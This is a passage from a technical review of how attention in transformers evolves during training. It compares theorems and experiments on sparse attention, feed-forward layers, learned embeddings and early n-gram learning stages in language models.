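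They tested a related prediction on four large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model continued a passage from a research paper, once with excerpts from that paper alone and once with excerpts from a second paper added. The two continuations were more similar when the passage was longer, as the theory predicts for a model that stays on topic. But a longer passage leaves fewer sensible continuations for any model, so the result is little evidence about attention.

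### Why the answers differ

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) uses a simpler model to show what determines whether attention ends up on a single token. The model has a single input, with one free attention score and one free value vector per position. Its output only has to point in a given direction, and many mixtures of positions can achieve that, so the task itself does not favour sparse attention.

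It becomes sparse anyway, because the position whose value vector starts out slightly better pulls ahead through the self-reinforcing loop described earlier. Let $s_0$ be the weight of this leading position and $s_j$ that of any other. If all attention scores start equal, then under the logistic loss

$$\frac{s_j(t)}{s_0(t)} \le \frac{1}{1 + (\delta/p)\,G(t)}, \qquad G(t) = \int_0^t \gamma(t')\,dt',$$

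where $p$ is the number of positions, $\delta$ the smallest initial difference between the positions, and $\gamma$ the size of the error signal. So what matters is $G$, the total error signal over the course of training.

With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the error shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Its total over training grows without limit, like $\ln t$, so one position eventually gets all the attention. With a squared loss, the error shrinks fast enough that its total stays finite, and attention remains a mixture. With a frozen head, the error never falls below a fixed level, so its total grows in proportion to $t$.

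This accounts for most of the disagreement:

| Analysis | What trains | What is fixed | Loss | Can the loss approach zero? | Attention in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | decoder and attention logits | nothing | cross-entropy | yes | one distinct token, at a logarithmic rate |
| Tarzanagh and colleagues, main theorems | query vector | prediction head | any decreasing loss | no | one token per input |
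| Vasudeva and colleagues, joint training | attention and decoder | nothing | exponential | yes | one token per input |
| Li and colleagues | attention matrix | values and head | negative log of attention on the next token | only if no tokens tie | the top-priority component |
| Varre and colleagues, logistic | attention scores and values | target direction | logistic | yes | one position, at a logarithmic rate |
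| Varre and colleagues, squared | attention scores and values | target vector | squared | yes | a mixture |

Varre and colleagues tested the link between sparse attention and the error signal by making a regression problem harder to fit. The error then lasted longer and attention became sparser. They also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences in which every token reveals the label. Changing a single token often flipped the prediction, which suggests that the model relied on very few tokens. This sensitivity faded with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

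Sparse attention alone therefore doesn't show that the selected token is especially informative. In this task all tokens are equally good, and small initial differences can determine which one receives the attention.

### At realistic training lengths

Of these results, the logarithmic ones come closest to how language models are normally trained, with the decoder and attention learning together under cross-entropy loss. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps only doubles $\ln t$, so the token that would eventually win is a poor guide to a model's attention after a realistic number of steps. It is more useful to predict that attention becomes sparser while the error is large, then nearly stops getting sparser while it is still spread over several tokens.

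The optimiser and the text could both change how far attention concentrates on a single token. The logarithmic rates assume plain gradient descent, where small gradients mean small steps. Normalised gradient descent removes that link, and common optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps. Real text also can't be predicted perfectly. When "keys" and "box" are both possible continuations, the best attention is a finite mixture, and more training brings the model closer to it. In models with a feed-forward layer, attention that has become sparse can also become dense again.

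Trained language models show the influence of the softmax. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models with matching training set-ups, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. On random samples of text, the softmax heads put a much larger fraction of their attention on the highest-weighted token. That token may be an attention sink, which is often just the first token in the text, so the comparison supports the prediction that attention is sparse but not the claim that attention favours predictive tokens.

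## What changes with feed-forward layers, residual connections and depth?

In the one-layer theory, the attention output goes straight to the decoder. Before decoding, an ordinary transformer adds the query token's own embedding (the residual connection), passes the result through a feed-forward layer, and repeats this block many times. Each hidden unit in the feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

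*JoMA*, a later paper by Tian and colleagues, analyzes a single block with a feed-forward layer and a residual connection. Its main result is a formula for the attention logits in terms of the feed-forward weights, so attention drops out of the equations.

### Attention logits as squared weights

Take a single query token and let $v_{kl}$ be the weight between hidden unit $k$ and contextual token $l$, which says how strongly the unit responds when attention rests on that token. As before, $c_l$ is the token's share of attention. Let $\sigma_k$ be the error signal that arrives at the weighted sum inside unit $k$. Gradient flow changes the weight at the rate

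$$\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_k\, c_l].$$

The simplest case is exponential attention, a softmax whose divisor stays constant. A small rise in the logit $z_l$ then raises $c_l$ in proportion to $c_l$ itself, and the sum inside unit $k$ changes by $v_{kl}$ times as much. Adding up the effects on all units gives

$$\frac{dz_l}{dt} = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k\, c_l] = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt}.$$

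The right-hand side is the rate at which half the sum of the squared weights grows. Integrating over time gives the invariant

$$z_l(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_k v_{kl}(t)^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the constant is zero if everything starts at zero. This holds for any activation function and any training data, as long as the embeddings are orthogonal and the logits are free parameters. It also assumes one learning rate for the whole block. With separate rates, the ratio of the attention rate to the feed-forward rate would multiply the sum, and the same ratio determines how far attention moves in Theorem 4 of *Scan and Snap*.

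Under exponential attention, no logit that starts at zero can ever become negative, because squares can't. "The" stays near zero while "keys" rises. In a real softmax, the shares compete, and the invariant gains a second term:

$$z_l = \tfrac12 \sum_k \Big( v_{kl}^2 - \bar c_l \sum_{l'} v_{kl'}^2 \Big) + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar c_l$ is the token's average share. The logit of a token therefore rises if its share of the squared weights is larger than its share of attention, and falls if it is smaller.

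In the first cabinet example, after one decoder step, "keys" has 35% of the squared weights and 15% of the average attention, "hinges" has 15% and 10%, and "the" has 0% and 50%. The formula changes their logits by +0.0032, +0.0009 and −0.0081. These are exactly half the updates calculated earlier, because there attention changed only after the decoder's step, whereas here the two change together. Adding a feed-forward layer therefore preserves both the preference for predictive tokens and the exception for rare clues, whose logits can still fall.

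The softmax version also requires that the attention shares in a sequence be uncorrelated with the updates that the sequence gives to the weights, and that the average shares stay constant over time. The second condition conflicts with the theory's aim of describing how attention changes, so the formula is at best an approximation once attention has moved far. In simulations with linear units, the logits it predicted still correlated highly with the true ones, but neither of its two terms alone correlated highly with them.

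### Linear units and a single winner

With attention eliminated, Tian and colleagues can follow the feed-forward weights alone. Their assumption of constant error statistics is exactly true only if the other layers are frozen. For a single linear unit with exponential attention, each weight then follows

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt} = \Delta_l\, e^{v_l^2/2},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the product of discriminativeness and frequency introduced earlier. The exponential factor expresses the self-reinforcing loop described earlier.

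Dividing the equations of two tokens and integrating shows that $\operatorname{erf}(v_l/\sqrt2)/\Delta_l$ is the same for every token at all times, where erf is the error function, which levels off at 1. (The published formula has $v_l/2$ inside the function, which doesn't fit the equation it comes from.) As the weight of the token with the largest $|\Delta|$ grows to infinity, its error function approaches 1 and every other weight approaches a finite limit. In the earlier example, "spare" had a $\Delta$ of 0.05 and "hinges" 0.0125, so the weight of "hinges" can never exceed 0.32, nor its logit 0.05.

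So the frequent clue still dominates, as in Theorem 3, but it no longer has to be a distinct token. However, the runaway growth depends on the constant error signal.

### Nonlinear units and a finite target

A ReLU unit passes a signal back only when its sum is positive, so the data that it learns from depend on its own weights. Tian and colleagues consider inputs that form clusters and a unit that already responds mainly to one of them. They also hold the unit's weight vector at length 1. Near the cluster, the equation becomes

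$$\frac{dv_l}{dt} \propto (\mu_l - v_l)\, e^{v_l^2/2},$$

where $\mu_l$ is how frequent token $l$ is in that cluster, rescaled so that the whole list $\mu$ has length 1. Every weight now has a finite target, $\mu_l$. Attention doesn't change the target, but it affects how fast the weight gets there.

Tokens with a large $\mu_l$, which Tian and colleagues call salient, arrive first. Close to the target, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, and the rates of two tokens $j$ and $k$ have the ratio

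$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu_j^2-\mu_k^2}{2}\Big).$$

For targets of 0.8 and 0.2, this ratio is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. If both weights start at zero, the salient one has covered 51% of its distance when the other has covered 50%, 93% when the other has covered 90%, and 99.7% when the other has covered 99%. The lag is small, and it can't become very large because targets between 0 and 1 limit the ratio to $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65.

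This leads to *JoMA*'s best-known prediction, that attention first becomes sparse, as the salient tokens gain weight, and then denser again, as the less salient ones catch up. In the linear case the weights of the less salient tokens stop growing, whereas here they keep growing until they reach their own targets. When Tian and colleagues simulated the equation, the entropy of attention fell and then rebounded.

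The equation explains the continued gains of rare tokens better than it explains a visible rebound. With targets of 0.8 and 0.2 and weights that start at zero, a hand calculation gives practically no rebound, so a visible one needs something more, such as larger targets. The contrast with linear units also depends a lot on the fixed length of the weight vector, since a linear unit held at length 1 would have a finite target too. In an appendix they label tentative, Tian and colleagues drop this constraint and find finite resting points for some units that two clusters pull in opposite directions, provided the pulls differ by less than a factor of two.

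### Does attention become dense again in practice?

Tian and colleagues trained transformers on two versions of WikiText with a learning rate of 0.0001. In one-layer models, attention entropy fell and then rose, much as in their simulation. Deeper models showed a similar curve in the top layers, but it was weaker in the bottom layers. Higher learning rates made attention extremely sparse, as in the *Scan and Snap* experiments. The runs whose attention entropy followed the predicted curve had the lowest validation loss.

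The pattern was less clear in larger models with published checkpoints (OPT-2.7B and three Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). Tian and colleagues therefore also looked at the stable rank of the feed-forward weights, which measures how many independent directions a matrix effectively uses. The stable rank should fall and recover along with the entropy. It did in the top layers, but in the bottom layers it only fell. They consider stable rank more reliable than entropy because it depends only on the weights, not on the choice of text.

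Later measurements give the rebound little support. *S^3* (2026) reports the attention entropy of Pythia-1.4B on ten fixed texts, each containing 1,024 tokens of written-out reasoning about a mathematics problem. Entropy dropped during roughly the first 2% of training and then stayed close to its final level.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) reports that the spread of the logits in some Pythia attention heads keeps growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of training time, so doubling the spread takes eight times as much training. The paper attributes this to near-ties, inputs with two candidates that the softmax can't yet separate. Some remain however large the spread $\beta$ becomes, and both the fraction of such inputs and the loss from them are proportional to $1/\beta$. The slope of that loss is proportional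 to $1/\beta^2$. The spread therefore grows at a rate proportional to $1/\beta^2$, which makes it follow the cube root of training time.

This growth is slower than runaway growth but much faster than the logarithmic growth in Theorem 4, and the weights don't seem to be settling at finite targets. Entropy averaged over heads can stay nearly flat even while some heads sharpen. The evidence for sparse-then-dense attention is therefore good in small models trained at a low learning rate and weak in ordinary language models.

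### Why several layers might need this order

Recovering the less salient tokens late in training has no obvious benefit in a single layer. Tian and colleagues argue that it matters in deep models because text is hierarchical. They calculate how often tokens co-occur in a hierarchy, but their argument is qualitative because they don't derive how several layers train on such data.

The analysis assumes that a tree of hidden yes-or-no variables generates the text. The variables at the top stand for broad topics, those further down for narrower ones, and the tokens are the leaves. Two tokens whose nearest common ancestor is $H$ levels up in a tree of depth $L$ occur together with a probability of about $1 - H/L$, if each level nearly determines the one below and each of the many topics switches on only its own branch. In a tree with five levels, tokens whose nearest common ancestor is one level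 up occur together about 80% of the time, and those whose nearest common ancestor is four levels up about 20%.

The first layer would start by linking closely related words, such as "filing" and "cabinet", and some of its hidden units would come to represent the pair. Such a unit works like a new token for the next layer. Pairs that are only loosely related as words may be strongly related as units, so the second layer can learn the link quickly. The first layer learns these weak links slowly, which leaves them for the layer where they are stronger.

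To test one part of this, Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on data from such trees and looked for the hidden unit that best matched each variable. The correlations were above 0.9 for the lowest variables and between roughly 0.55 and 0.8 one level up. These results show that the units came to represent the hierarchy, but they don't show that attention learned it from the bottom up.

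On real text, deeper layers can move away from uniform attention before earlier ones do, as happened in the language model studied in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026). On a scale where uniform attention scores 1, the attention entropy of layer 12 fell from 0.95 at step 128 to 0.54 at step 512. Layer 1 was still at 0.98 after 1,000 steps.

This can do harm, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning Less Is More* using a 270-million-parameter model. For a short period early in training, they cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper half of the layers to a quarter and changed nothing else. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, improved from 26.8 to 26.3, and the model needed 13% less text to reach the loss of the ordinary run. Halving the learning rate of the whole model worsened perplexity to 31.4.

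In the ordinary run, the upper layers already had sharp attention and depended on it after 3% of training. Switching off their queries and keys at that point raised perplexity by 82, compared with 0.35 in the slowed run. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had become tied to features that the lower layers were still changing. Softmax makes such a mistake hard to undo, because tokens that get very little attention receive almost no gradient.

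The result supports the idea that lower layers should learn first, but shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this order. The benefit of slowing the upper attention also depends on the type of feed-forward layer. Many recent models use gated layers, which multiply two projections of the input and so weaken features that appear in only one of them. With gated layers, slowing the upper attention improved perplexity by only 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.59 in the matching run without gates.

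Something like the salient-first order appears when a task requires several attention patterns. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), transformers learned such patterns one at a time, in order of statistical importance. All heads first concentrated on the most important pattern and only later specialised.

### Training all the matrices together

*JoMA* treats the attention logits as free parameters and the incoming signals as constant. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made neither simplification in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*. They trained the query, key and value matrices and a linear feed-forward layer together from random weights.

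The task is to detect whether two target words both occur in a text, as a model must to answer "Is Bob eating a banana?" Half of the training texts contain both words, and the rest are split equally among texts with only the first word, only the second, and neither. Every text also contains one common token, which plays the role of "the", and the remaining words are random.

Training has two phases. In the first, the feed-forward and value weights learn to classify every training text correctly while attention hardly changes. The loss is still large when this phase ends because the model classifies the texts correctly only by a small margin. In the second phase, attention changes along with these weights, and the loss drops almost to zero. When one target word is the query, the attention logit of the other target word rises and that of the common token falls.

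Attention therefore still learns second without free tables, special starting values or frozen parts, but the common token loses attention for a different reason. In the balanced cabinet example, the decoder learns nothing about "the", whereas here the common token acquires a strong negative value because it has to act as a threshold. Suppose each target word adds 2 to the output and the common token adds −3. Two targets then give +1 and a single target gives −1, both of which are correct. Three quarters of the texts that contain a given target word are positive, so for that query the common token mostly pushes the output in the wrong direction, and its logit falls.

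The theorem is more informative about the direction in which attention moves than about how much it matters. The change in each logit, as given by the theorem's formula, shrinks as the model gets wider, so in very wide models attention stays close to uniform and performance depends mostly on the other weights. The proof also assumes that each irrelevant word appears only once in the training set.

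### Which layers learn the generic continuation

The model needs the threshold in this example in every text, but the threshold doesn't have to come from attention. In a model with a residual connection, a feed-forward layer can predict the usual continuation from the query token alone. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) examined how training divides predictions between feed-forward layers and attention. They distinguish *distributional associations*, which depend only on the last token, from *in-context reasoning*, which requires earlier ones. After "John gave a book to", "the" is a plausible continuation whatever came before "to", while predicting "Mary" requires the earlier context.

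Here "the" is a possible next token, whereas the common tokens discussed so far were tokens in the context. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues involves both roles. They generated sequences of 256 characters with letter statistics from Shakespeare. One character serves as a trigger, and each sequence has its own target character. Either the target or a noise character follows each trigger, with equal probability. The sequence ends with a trigger, and the model has to predict the next character. The noise character is the same in all sequences, so the model can predict it from the trigger alone, but it can find the target only in the context.

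In a two-layer transformer, the parts learned as follows:

- Within about five steps, the model predicted the noise character with a probability close to 1.
- More slowly, attention in the second layer learned to look up what had followed earlier triggers (the mechanism known as an induction head). It attended to the target and avoided the noise character.
- The finished model gave the noise character a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for these data.

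Chen and colleagues then removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, and the probability of the target rose from about one half to 0.98. That layer had stored the generic continuation, while attention had learned to use the context. This division of roles depends on the architecture. When they removed the first feed-forward layer instead, the model predicted mostly noise, but if the second layer was linear, removing either layer helped. In models without any feed-forward layers, attention's value matrices had to store the noise as well.

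The same order appears in Pythia-1B. Chen and colleagues tested the model on 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". From about step 10, the model predicted "the". It did not prefer the correct name to both "the" and the other name until after about 2,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues used LASER on this model, which replaces one weight matrix with a simpler approximation made of its strongest components, rather than removing whole layers. Applying LASER to a single feed-forward matrix at step 14,000 raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30 and that of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03. "The" is also a valid continuation here, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain". The gains are best cases, because Chen and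 colleagues searched for the layer and the degree of simplification that worked best on each task.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | 1 example | 1 example, LASER | 8 examples | 8 examples, LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
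| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Simplifying a feed-forward matrix helped when the prompt gave little guidance and did slight harm when it gave more.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, located generic predictions by searching Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of weights that reproduce the probability of each next token given only the current one when all other weights are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights (not counting embeddings) were enough for a correlation of 0.96. At the end of training, 82% of the selected weights were in feed-forward layers, with the largest group in the first layer, and only 6% were in query and key matrices. Removing the selected weights made the full model produce incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. The search picked the first layer even in an untrained model, so the location may reflect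 the architecture as much as what the model learned.

In a model with a residual connection, contextual tokens don't have to supply the base rate. Chen and colleagues proved that in the first gradient step of a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, the feed-forward layer learns the generic continuation faster than attention does. At equal learning rates, it raises the score of the noise token about $N$ times as much as attention does, where $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens. It also needs far fewer training examples to do so reliably.

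A second theorem covers the next stage, in which attention learns to weight the target more heavily than the noise token. In the simplified data, the noise token is rarer than the others, so the value matrix has learned less from it, and attention shifts towards the tokens the matrix has learned more from. The theorem therefore doesn't show that being generic is what makes attention avoid the noise token. Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if the noise token were more frequent than the others, as "the" is in English.

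## Can attention favour common tokens first?

In a model that learns its own embeddings, attention can focus on the most frequent token before more useful ones. *Focus and Dilution*, a follow-up to Chen and Luo's work on small starting weights, derives this for a one-layer transformer. The focus later fades, and the cycle repeats with the next most frequent token.

### The model and the data

The transformer has a single attention layer and no residual connection, feed-forward layer, normalisation or positional encoding. If $U$ is the matrix of embeddings and $W_O$ the output matrix, the decoder table and the attention logits are

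$$Y = U W_O, \qquad Z = U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top .$$

Each token's embedding therefore affects both its decoder entries and all of its attention logits. All four matrices start from small random numbers and train at the same rate. The query token can attend to itself.

The training data come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Its table of transition probabilities is

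$$P = \lambda I + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1 \pi^\top .$$

The current token repeats with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise, the process draws the next token at random with frequencies $\pi$. If tokens A, B, C and D have frequencies of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the token after A has a 94% chance of being A. The token after B has an 82% chance of being B and a 14% chance of being A. So A is the most likely next token overall, but not after B, C or D.

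The theory assumes one frequent token, rare tokens of equal frequency, and very long sequences. Every context then has the same composition, here 70% A and 10% each of the others, so the earlier tokens add no information about the next token once the query is known.

### The embeddings collapse onto one direction

At first, attention is uniform and the model gives each of the $d$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/d$. The gradient pushes the decoder entry of token $l$ for next token $n$ in proportion to

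$$\pi_l\Big(\pi_n - \frac1d\Big).$$

This is again a table of counts, but every row is a multiple of the same list, so the weights have only one direction in which to grow. The embeddings grow in proportion to the output matrix and the output matrix in proportion to the embeddings. This exponential growth soon swamps the random start, and up to their overall size the two matrices become

$$U \approx \pi\,\alpha^\top, \qquad W_O \approx \alpha\Big(\pi - \frac1d\mathbf 1\Big)^{\!\top},$$

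where the direction of the vector $\alpha$ depends on the random start. All embeddings now point the same way and differ only in length. A's embedding is seven times as long as B's because A is seven times as frequent.

The growth ends when the model predicts the overall frequencies, 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, after every query. Attention has hardly changed by then.

### Attention leaves a saddle point

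This state is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss slopes down in some directions and up in others. Gradient descent slows down near such a point and then leaves it along a downhill direction. This movement is hard to see at first because the distance from the saddle grows exponentially from a tiny value.

Here, only attention offers a way down, and only one. The query and key matrices both align with $\alpha$ and grow at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, which gives the logits the form

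$$Z \propto \pi\pi^\top .$$

For every query, A has the highest logit.

Shifting attention towards A lowers the average loss even though it makes some predictions worse. Every decoder row favours A as the next token, and A's own row does so most strongly, so more attention to A raises A's predicted probability. That helps after A, where this probability should rise from 70% to 94%, and hurts after the other tokens, where it should fall from 70% to 14%. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two errors cancel (0.7 × 0.24 = 0.3 × 0.56). But A's long embedding makes attention shift seven times as far when A is the query, so the gain outweighs the harm.

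According to the theorem, every query attends only to A in the limit of large attention weights. But rare queries would approach this limit much later. By the time B gives A 90% of its attention, A would already give itself more than 99.99%. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the saddle, where the attention weights are still small, so it establishes the direction of the shift but not its size.

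### The focus weakens

While all embeddings lie on one line, a single coordinate $\gamma$ describes each token. The logit for query $i$ and token $l$ is $\eta\gamma_i\gamma_l$, where $\eta$ is the overall strength of attention. B's preference for A over C is then

$$\eta\,\gamma_B(\gamma_A - \gamma_B).$$

As attention strengthens, it changes the embeddings. The quantity

$$(1-\pi_A)\,\gamma_A - (d-1)\,\pi_A\,\gamma_B$$

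is zero at the saddle and then grows exponentially, so A's coordinate moves apart from the others. *Focus and Dilution* concludes that they must move in opposite directions, but the formula alone would also allow both to grow, with A growing faster. If B's coordinate does shrink, its focus on A weakens, and if it becomes negative, B turns away from A. The table shows this for invented values, with $\eta$ fixed at 2 and A's coordinate at 2.1.

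| Coordinate of B, C and D | Attention from B to A |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% |
| 0 | 70% |
| −0.3 | 36% |
| −0.7 | 4% |

The appendix constructs a possible end point of this stage for three tokens, A, B and C. A attends only to itself, while B and C ignore A and divide their attention equally between themselves. The model's predictions after A are correct. After B or C, it predicts the average of what should follow each, because it can't yet distinguish B from C. The proof shows that this end point exists, but not that training reaches it.

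### A new direction opens

If B and C are equally frequent, the model can get stuck at this point because the gradient is zero and, to leading order, a small departure from the line neither grows nor shrinks. Real tokens rarely have exactly equal frequencies, so the analysis raises B's frequency by a small amount $\delta$ and lowers C's by the same amount.

That lets the model leave the line. Some departure from the line grows at a rate proportional to $\delta$, except at special parameter values where two terms cancel. Any instability along the line grows much more slowly, at a rate of at most order $\delta^2$. The embeddings of B and C can therefore separate in a new direction, but this takes longer the closer their frequencies are.

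The same stages would then repeat for the remaining tokens, with the most frequent of them in A's role. *Focus and Dilution* bases this hypothesis on experiments and does not prove it.

### The cycle on synthetic data

The main experiment used four tokens with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. (The appendix instead describes frequencies that halve from one token to the next, which would give about 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07.) The model had embeddings with 256 entries and trained on 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens, with $\lambda$ = 0.8.

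The embeddings first lined up in one direction. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose for all queries at once. That token then attended increasingly to itself, while the other three attended to it less and their embeddings shrank. Their embeddings then grew again, for the first time with a large component at right angles to that of the most frequent token. Later, the second most frequent token took the most frequent token's place, and the embeddings of the last two shrank and regrew in turn.

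The order matches the theory, although the experiment departs from the theory's assumptions. It used the Adam optimiser instead of gradient flow, and the three rarer tokens had very different frequencies. The contexts were also short. With a repetition probability of 0.8, even a token with an overall frequency of 1% fills more than a quarter of the context on average when it is the query, compared with 1% in the theory. So the cycle doesn't seem to need identical contexts, but other causes could contribute to it when contexts are short.

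### The cycle on real text

The same simplified transformer was also trained on WikiText and TinyStories, and its attention was tracked on short lists of tokens rather than sentences. The WikiText list was "the", a comma, a whitespace token, "ter", "end" and "continue", with "continue" as the query. Each token appears only once, so differences in attention reflect differences in the logits.

Attention from "continue" first became more diffuse, then focused on the whitespace token, became diffuse again and finally focused on "continue" itself. The initial spreading has no counterpart in the theory, where attention starts out uniform. The whitespace token's embedding kept growing while those of other tokens shrank for a time. The TinyStories model behaved similarly on the tokens "the", comma, "a", "full" and "been". Even the most frequent tokens' embeddings occasionally shrank, which *Focus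 and Dilution* attributes to the varying content of the training batches.

These results cover a few selected tokens and are not averaged over many queries. The final focus on the query itself may also be specific to this architecture. Without a residual connection, attending to the query is the most direct way for the model to learn which token usually follows the query.

The paper states similar limitations. Its analysis covers one layer with one head, so it leaves out interactions between layers and between heads. The effect of layer normalisation remains open, and the paper describes its evidence from real text as preliminary.

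### How the assumptions differ

In the one-layer theory of Tian and colleagues, a single common token loses attention from the start of training. The two analyses differ in almost every assumption that could affect this result.

| | Tian and colleagues | *Focus and Dilution* |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | none, since every logit is a free parameter | learned, and shared by attention and decoder |
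| Starting point | both tables exactly zero | small random weights |
| Speed of the decoder | much faster than attention | same learning rate |
| Attention output | rescaled to unit length | not rescaled |
| Query token | can't attend to itself | can attend to itself |
| Contexts | differ between next tokens | same composition for all next tokens |
| Token in question | occurs with several next tokens | most frequent, and likeliest next token |

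The theorems are compatible because no dataset satisfies both sets of conditions. In the long Markov sequences, every token occurs before every possible next token. By Tian and colleagues' definition, all tokens are therefore common and none is distinct, and their sequence classes would overlap completely. The disagreement is about what to expect in cases that neither theorem covers, such as real text.

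How fast the decoder learns probably doesn't explain it. Even at equal learning rates, the embeddings and output matrix settle before attention starts to change, so in both analyses attention responds to a decoder that has already learned.

### What free logits would do with the same data

The embeddings are a more likely cause. The appendix of *Focus and Dilution* gives the gradient on each logit at the saddle point. If the logits were free parameters, they would follow this gradient directly. A hand calculation for the four-token example gives the changes below. Only the ratios within a column matter.

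| Query | Contextual token | Free logits | Collapsed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +9 | +49 |
| A | B, C or D | −3 | +7 |
| B, C or D | A | −3 | +7 |
| B, C or D | B, C or D | +1 | +1 |

With free logits, A's attention to itself increases and the rare queries' attention to A decreases, and both changes improve the prediction. Collapsed embeddings can't produce both changes at once. All coordinates have the same sign, so any change that increases A's attention to itself also increases the attention of B, C and D to A.

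The free logits have the same pattern as logits produced by coordinates of 3 for A and −1 for each rare token. The learned embeddings reach this arrangement after the dilution. The early focus on A therefore seems to be a detour caused by the collapsed embeddings. This is an inference from the gradient formula, not a reported experiment.

Other results suggest that the collapse needs special conditions. Wu and colleagues also trained the embeddings, but attention favoured the predictive tokens. In their theorem, each text contains one token that determines the label, and all its other tokens are equally common in both classes. The embeddings take one large gradient step and then stay fixed while the vector that sets the attention trains. If this vector's direction converges, it selects all the tokens that determine the label.

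Two differences could explain why frequency didn't dominate there. The embeddings started with a length of about 1, compared with about 1/16 in the synthetic Markov experiment, so their random directions kept the tokens distinct. The classes' effects on uninformative words also cancelled out. In the Markov data, by contrast, unequal next-token frequencies drive the collapse. If all tokens were equally frequent, $\pi_n - 1/d$ would be zero and the initial push would disappear.

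Low-rank attention alone isn't enough to make attention favour common tokens first either. In the second stage of Chen and Luo's theory, the query and key matrices also grow along a single direction, but the input embeddings are fixed. That direction depends on which tokens push the output towards the correct label, not on frequency alone. In the model of Im and colleagues, which also starts near zero, each pair of tokens has its own attention entry. Frequency scales the updates to these entries but doesn't determine their sign.

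Normalisation could prevent the early focus. Collapsed embeddings differ only in length, so rescaling them to the same length before attention would make every logit equal for a given query. Rescaling the attention output would also remove any benefit from focusing, because every mixture of tokens would then give the decoder the same input. Most language models normalise at several points, so the proven mechanism may not operate in them, although another mechanism might still produce an early focus.

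### What "common" means

In the Markov data, attention focuses on the frequent token A because tokens tend to repeat. A is the best guess after A, and attention to A raises the probability of that guess. The frequent token is therefore informative, unlike "the" in the cabinet example.

If $\lambda$ were slightly negative, tokens would repeat less often than chance. The same equations would make the query and key matrices grow with opposite signs, and every query would at first attend less to A. More generally, the collapsed model focuses on frequent tokens if frequent next tokens tend to follow frequent queries. English text has examples of both patterns, since mostly rarer words follow "the" but frequent ones often follow a comma.

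When a word appears equally often before equally likely next tokens, focusing attention doesn't help the collapsed model predict which token comes next. Attention can change only the length of the decoder's input, which shifts probability between frequent and infrequent next tokens. It can't help the model choose between "are" and "is" if both are equally frequent.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training two versions of the model, one with small learned embeddings and one with free logits, on three kinds of data. The formulas predict different first movements of attention:

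| Data | Learned embeddings | Free logits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens tend to repeat ($\lambda$ = 0.8) | every query turns to A | A turns to itself, the others turn away from A |
| Tokens tend not to repeat ($\lambda$ = −0.1) | every query turns away from A | A turns away from itself, the others turn to A |
| "The" is equally frequent before equally likely next tokens | no early gain for "the" | "the" loses attention |

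The experiment would have to measure logits separately for each query. In the first dataset, average attention to A rises even with free logits, because A is the query 70% of the time. If "the" gained attention early in the third dataset, frequency alone would attract attention, and the explanation based on repetition would be wrong. Repeating the runs with larger starting weights and with normalisation would show whether the early focus still occurs in a more ordinary transformer.

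## How does this shape the early course of language-model training?

Language models tend to learn simple statistics first. Early in training, their predictions match the overall frequencies of tokens (unigram statistics), then the frequencies of adjacent pairs (bigram statistics), and later those of longer sequences (*n*-gram statistics, where *n* is the number of tokens in a row). The first two stages need hardly any change in attention. Selective attention matters more afterwards, when the model must find a few useful tokens in a long context. It also helps explain why some abilities appear suddenly.

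### From single tokens to longer context

Chang and Bergen measured the first two stages in two LSTMs and two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). All four models' predictions moved towards overall token frequencies, then towards bigram probabilities, and then away from both. During the frequency stage, one LSTM's prediction of the rare word "lollipop" became worse than a uniform guess.

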